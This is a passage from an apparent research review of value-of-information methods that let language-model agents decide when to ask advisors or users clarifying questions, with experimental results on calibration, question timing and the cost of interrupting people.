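The rule does have the practical advantage that nobody has to choose the number of calls for each task. On five tasks, Shihab and colleagues compared it with a fixed budget, chosen for each task from results on the other four. On average, the fixed budget fell short of each task's best budget by 0.0078. The rule fell short by 0.0017 with one advisor and did very slightly better than the best budget with the other, although these averages have no uncertainty intervals. On GoToObj, the rule also made fewer calls as the penalty per call rose, from 4.16 per episode with no penalty to 0.56 at a penalty of 0.01 and none at 0.05.

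### How accurate the estimates were

To set the calibrated margin, Shihab and colleagues copied the simulated environment at a sample of decision points and ran each copy forward with and without the advice. They compared the measured gains with the agent's estimates and chose a margin to cover 90% of the errors. On new data it covered 97%. But at most of these points the advice would rarely have changed the agent's decision, so the estimates had little room for error. Where the agent estimated that advice had positive value, and so might have asked for it, the margin covered only 47% of the errors.

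A separate margin for these cases raised the figure to 85%, but it was still between 30% and 43% in the worst subgroups. The agent's return did not measurably change. Shihab and colleagues propose recalibrating on cases where the agent asked, the reply changed its action, and the estimated value was close to the query cost. They also point out that outside a simulator, it is often impossible to copy a situation and run it twice.

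The margin with a formal guarantee was 2.14, which is more than any query in these tasks could be worth, so the agent never asked. The largest part of this margin grows with episode length and shrinks with the square root of the number of replies sampled at each decision point, so halving that part would take four times as many replies.

The rule worked better when the estimates were accurate. In a simulated combination lock, Shihab and colleagues could calculate the exact value of each query and use it for calibration. The agent then gained 0.027 ± 0.007 over never asking and made 0.12 queries per episode, compared with 7.8 for always asking. This suggests that the problem in BabyAI was the estimates of a reply's value, not the decision rule.

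Asking the same language model again is a poor way to check its advice, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In the earlier example with two moderators, the second favourable verdict helped only because the moderators' errors were independent. A second verdict that merely repeated the first would have added no information.

Shihab and colleagues address this in several ways. When they calculate the guaranteed margin, they count all the simulated outcomes of one reply as a single sample. The agent also learns to predict the advisor's replies, so the estimated value of asking should fall if the advice is repeatedly useless. Finally, the safety check can block a bad suggestion, but only after the agent has used a query to get it.

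In a test with deliberately corrupted suggestions, agents with the check followed about 47% of the corrupted suggestions and 65% of the correct ones. Agents without the check followed every corrupted suggestion. But when half of the suggestions were corrupted, agents without the check earned slightly more, by 0.022 ± 0.022 on one task and 0.026 ± 0.015 on the other, because the check also rejected about a third of the correct suggestions.

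### Asking users what they meant

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to a language model that can ask its user a question before it acts. For example, a request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget and the preferred departure time. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then estimates the EVSI of each candidate question by simulating the possible answers and working out how each would change those probabilities. It asks the question with the highest EVSI if that value is greater than the penalty for asking.

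Dong and colleagues tested the method on flight bookings, online shopping and two guessing games. A correct guess was worth 1 when the model had to identify an animal and 10 when it had to diagnose a disease. The comparison included rules under which the model asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until its stated confidence reached a threshold, each with its best setting. They report that their method, without tuning, matched or beat the best of these rules in 18 of 20 conditions. The next table gives combined results for the two guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

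| Price per question | Best simple rule | Return of that rule | Return of the value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The method did best at moderate prices and lost at the two highest. An agent with exact estimates would do no worse on average than one that never asks, because it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the price. The model may have overestimated the gains, or the scoring may have deducted more for each question than the agent's calculation did. When the price rises by 0.01, the return of the rule that always asks five questions falls by 0.55, as if each question in the medical game had cost ten times the stated price. The agent's calculation,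 as the paper describes it, subtracts the price only once.

Dong and colleagues also checked the model's probabilities by comparing its confidence in its top guess with how often that guess was right. The probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were higher. The team expects the method to improve as other researchers improve language models' calibration when information is missing.

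### When the user can correct a mistake

An assistant may not need to ask first when the user can easily correct it afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that accounts for this. The assistant keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean and compares the value of asking first with the value of acting at once. The value of acting at once includes what the assistant could learn from a correction.

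One test of REVOIR used ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user, and a language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, direct answers scored 0.495, while answers rephrased from the correct one scored 0.619. At one setting, REVOIR asked an average of 5.2 questions when its answer ended the conversation and 2.4 when the user could correct the answer. With 1.2 corrections, its score rose from 0.550 to 0.569. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were possible, although corrections made the questions less necessary.

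With this small model, REVOIR had almost no advantage over ReAct, a standard prompting method in which the model reasons in writing before each step. REVOIR scored 0.544 with about four questions, and ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8. With the larger models Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR was more accurate than ReAct. ReAct asked very few questions with these models, and even fewer when GPT-5.4-mini spent more effort on reasoning.

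Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it hedged, answering ambiguous questions with a list of possibilities, than with any method that asked the user a clarifying question. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, for example, it named the actors from the original film, the remake and three television versions, one of whom was likely the one the user wanted. The scoring did not penalize long answers, but a user who wants a short answer might prefer a clarifying question.

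REVOIR succeeded most clearly in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to prepare breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The table shows results for users whose preferences were new to the methods.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
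| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, beliefs about whole preference profiles | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate belief about each preference | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| The same, with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |

REVOIR almost matched the assistant that always asked, with a tenth as many questions, but only when it kept a separate belief about each preference. When it treated each user's preferences as a single unit, it did no better than ReAct. The decision rule was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from a better representation of the assistant's uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the results for the other methods from an earlier paper.

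### Training a model to know when to stop

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to recognise when it has enough information, rather than calculating the value of each question. It trains on pairs of simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient that are identical except for the last question and answer. In one conversation, this last exchange sharply improves a separate model's chance of making the right diagnosis, and the language model learns to stop. In the other, the last exchange leaves that chance below 30%, and the language model learns to continue. Because the conversations otherwise match, the language model can't learn to stop just because a conversation is long. Each example also includes a written explanation of why stopping or continuing is right.

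Liu and colleagues compared each model with a rule that always stopped after the same number of questions as that model asked on average. On 100 new problems, CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than its rule. A model with ordinary training on the same number of examples did about as well as its rule, and had mostly learned to stop as the conversation grew longer. On 200 skin problems, a type of case absent from the training data, CaRT still beat the rule, but by less. The untrained model and the one with ordinary training both did worse than the rule on these problems.

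The explanations had mixed effects. When a model had to decide whether a conversation contained enough information, it was right 85% of the time after training without explanations and 66% after training with them, compared with 57% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the 85% partly reflects overfitting. They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations, and it was right 77% of the time for the model trained with explanations and 65% for the one trained without. But this test used only about 30 conversations, too few to settle the matter.

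Training a model to recognize when it has enough information is also different from having it estimate the value of information. CaRT's training labels depend on the chance of a correct diagnosis, not on the cost of a question. If that cost rose tenfold, the model would still stop at the same point, whereas Dong and colleagues' rule would adjust.

### When in a task to ask

The value of an answer also depends on how much of the task the agent has already done. Gulati and colleagues, whose experiment supplied missing information at fixed points in a run, explain this in terms of commitment. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing item. The agent can't undo those actions, so the value of the answer is at most

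value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

An unclear goal affects nearly every action from the start, while a missing data source affects only the steps that use it. In the tool-use tasks described earlier, learning the goal 10% of the way through nearly doubled the success rate, but learning it at 30% raised the rate by only 10 percentage points, and at 50% by only 4. Learning the data source raised the rate by 13 points at 10%, and by 3 points at both 30% and 50%.

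The results for software repair tasks contradict the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the halfway mark is worse than none. The table shows the chance of at least one success in three attempts, by how far the agent had got when it received the information.

| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
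| Goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Rule or limit | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Data source | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

Information helped in all three rows, even when it arrived at the latest injection time. The figures are noisy, though, since agents seem to do better when they learn the data source slightly late than when they know it from the start. Some repairs took only one action, so their five injection times were all the same.

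Gulati and colleagues then ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which three models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this gap to their questions.

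Gulati and colleagues recommend that agents check the goal within the first few actions and ask about data sources before the halfway mark. A value-of-information rule has to account for what the agent can no longer change, or it will overestimate the value of late questions. REVOIR avoids this problem in the kitchen by asking all its questions before it starts to cook, but that isn't possible in tasks where the agent discovers what it needs to know along the way.

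### What a question costs a person

A penalty for interrupting a person is harder to set than one for querying a language model, which can be based on the computing bill. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question, although a fifth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first. They describe this as a simplification, and their method would also work with a more realistic penalty if somebody measured one with real users. They add that users should be free to decline a question.

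Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set a limit on the number of words in each message. Messages within the limit have zero cost, and the cost then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. With a limit of 50 words, a 75-word answer from the user has a cost of 0.5. This discourages questions that need long answers, but the assistant can ask any number of short questions at zero cost. In the experiments, a separate cap of ten questions kept it from asking indefinitely.

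Another weakness of these experiments is that the simulated users know exactly what they want and usually answer truthfully and at once. In Gulati and colleagues' experiment, the agent received the exact missing text and had no way to ask for it. The researchers treat the measured values as upper limits, because agents may plan differently when they know they can't ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their simulated user less ideal by having it brush off 20% of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR didn't account for such replies, but it still gave the most accurate answers when its answer ended the conversation. With the smallest model, they also tried rates of up to 90%, and REVOIR's accuracy held up well while ReAct's fell noticeably.

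Nguyen-Hien and colleagues then compared the simulated user with nine people, who read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers that it accepted, but also 10 of the 18 that it rejected, though several of those answers missed the intended meaning. A simulated user who is harder to satisfy than a real one could make clarification look more valuable than it is. The nine people never had to answer questions, so the comparison couldn't measure how much the questions would have bothered them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step before deploying such an assistant.
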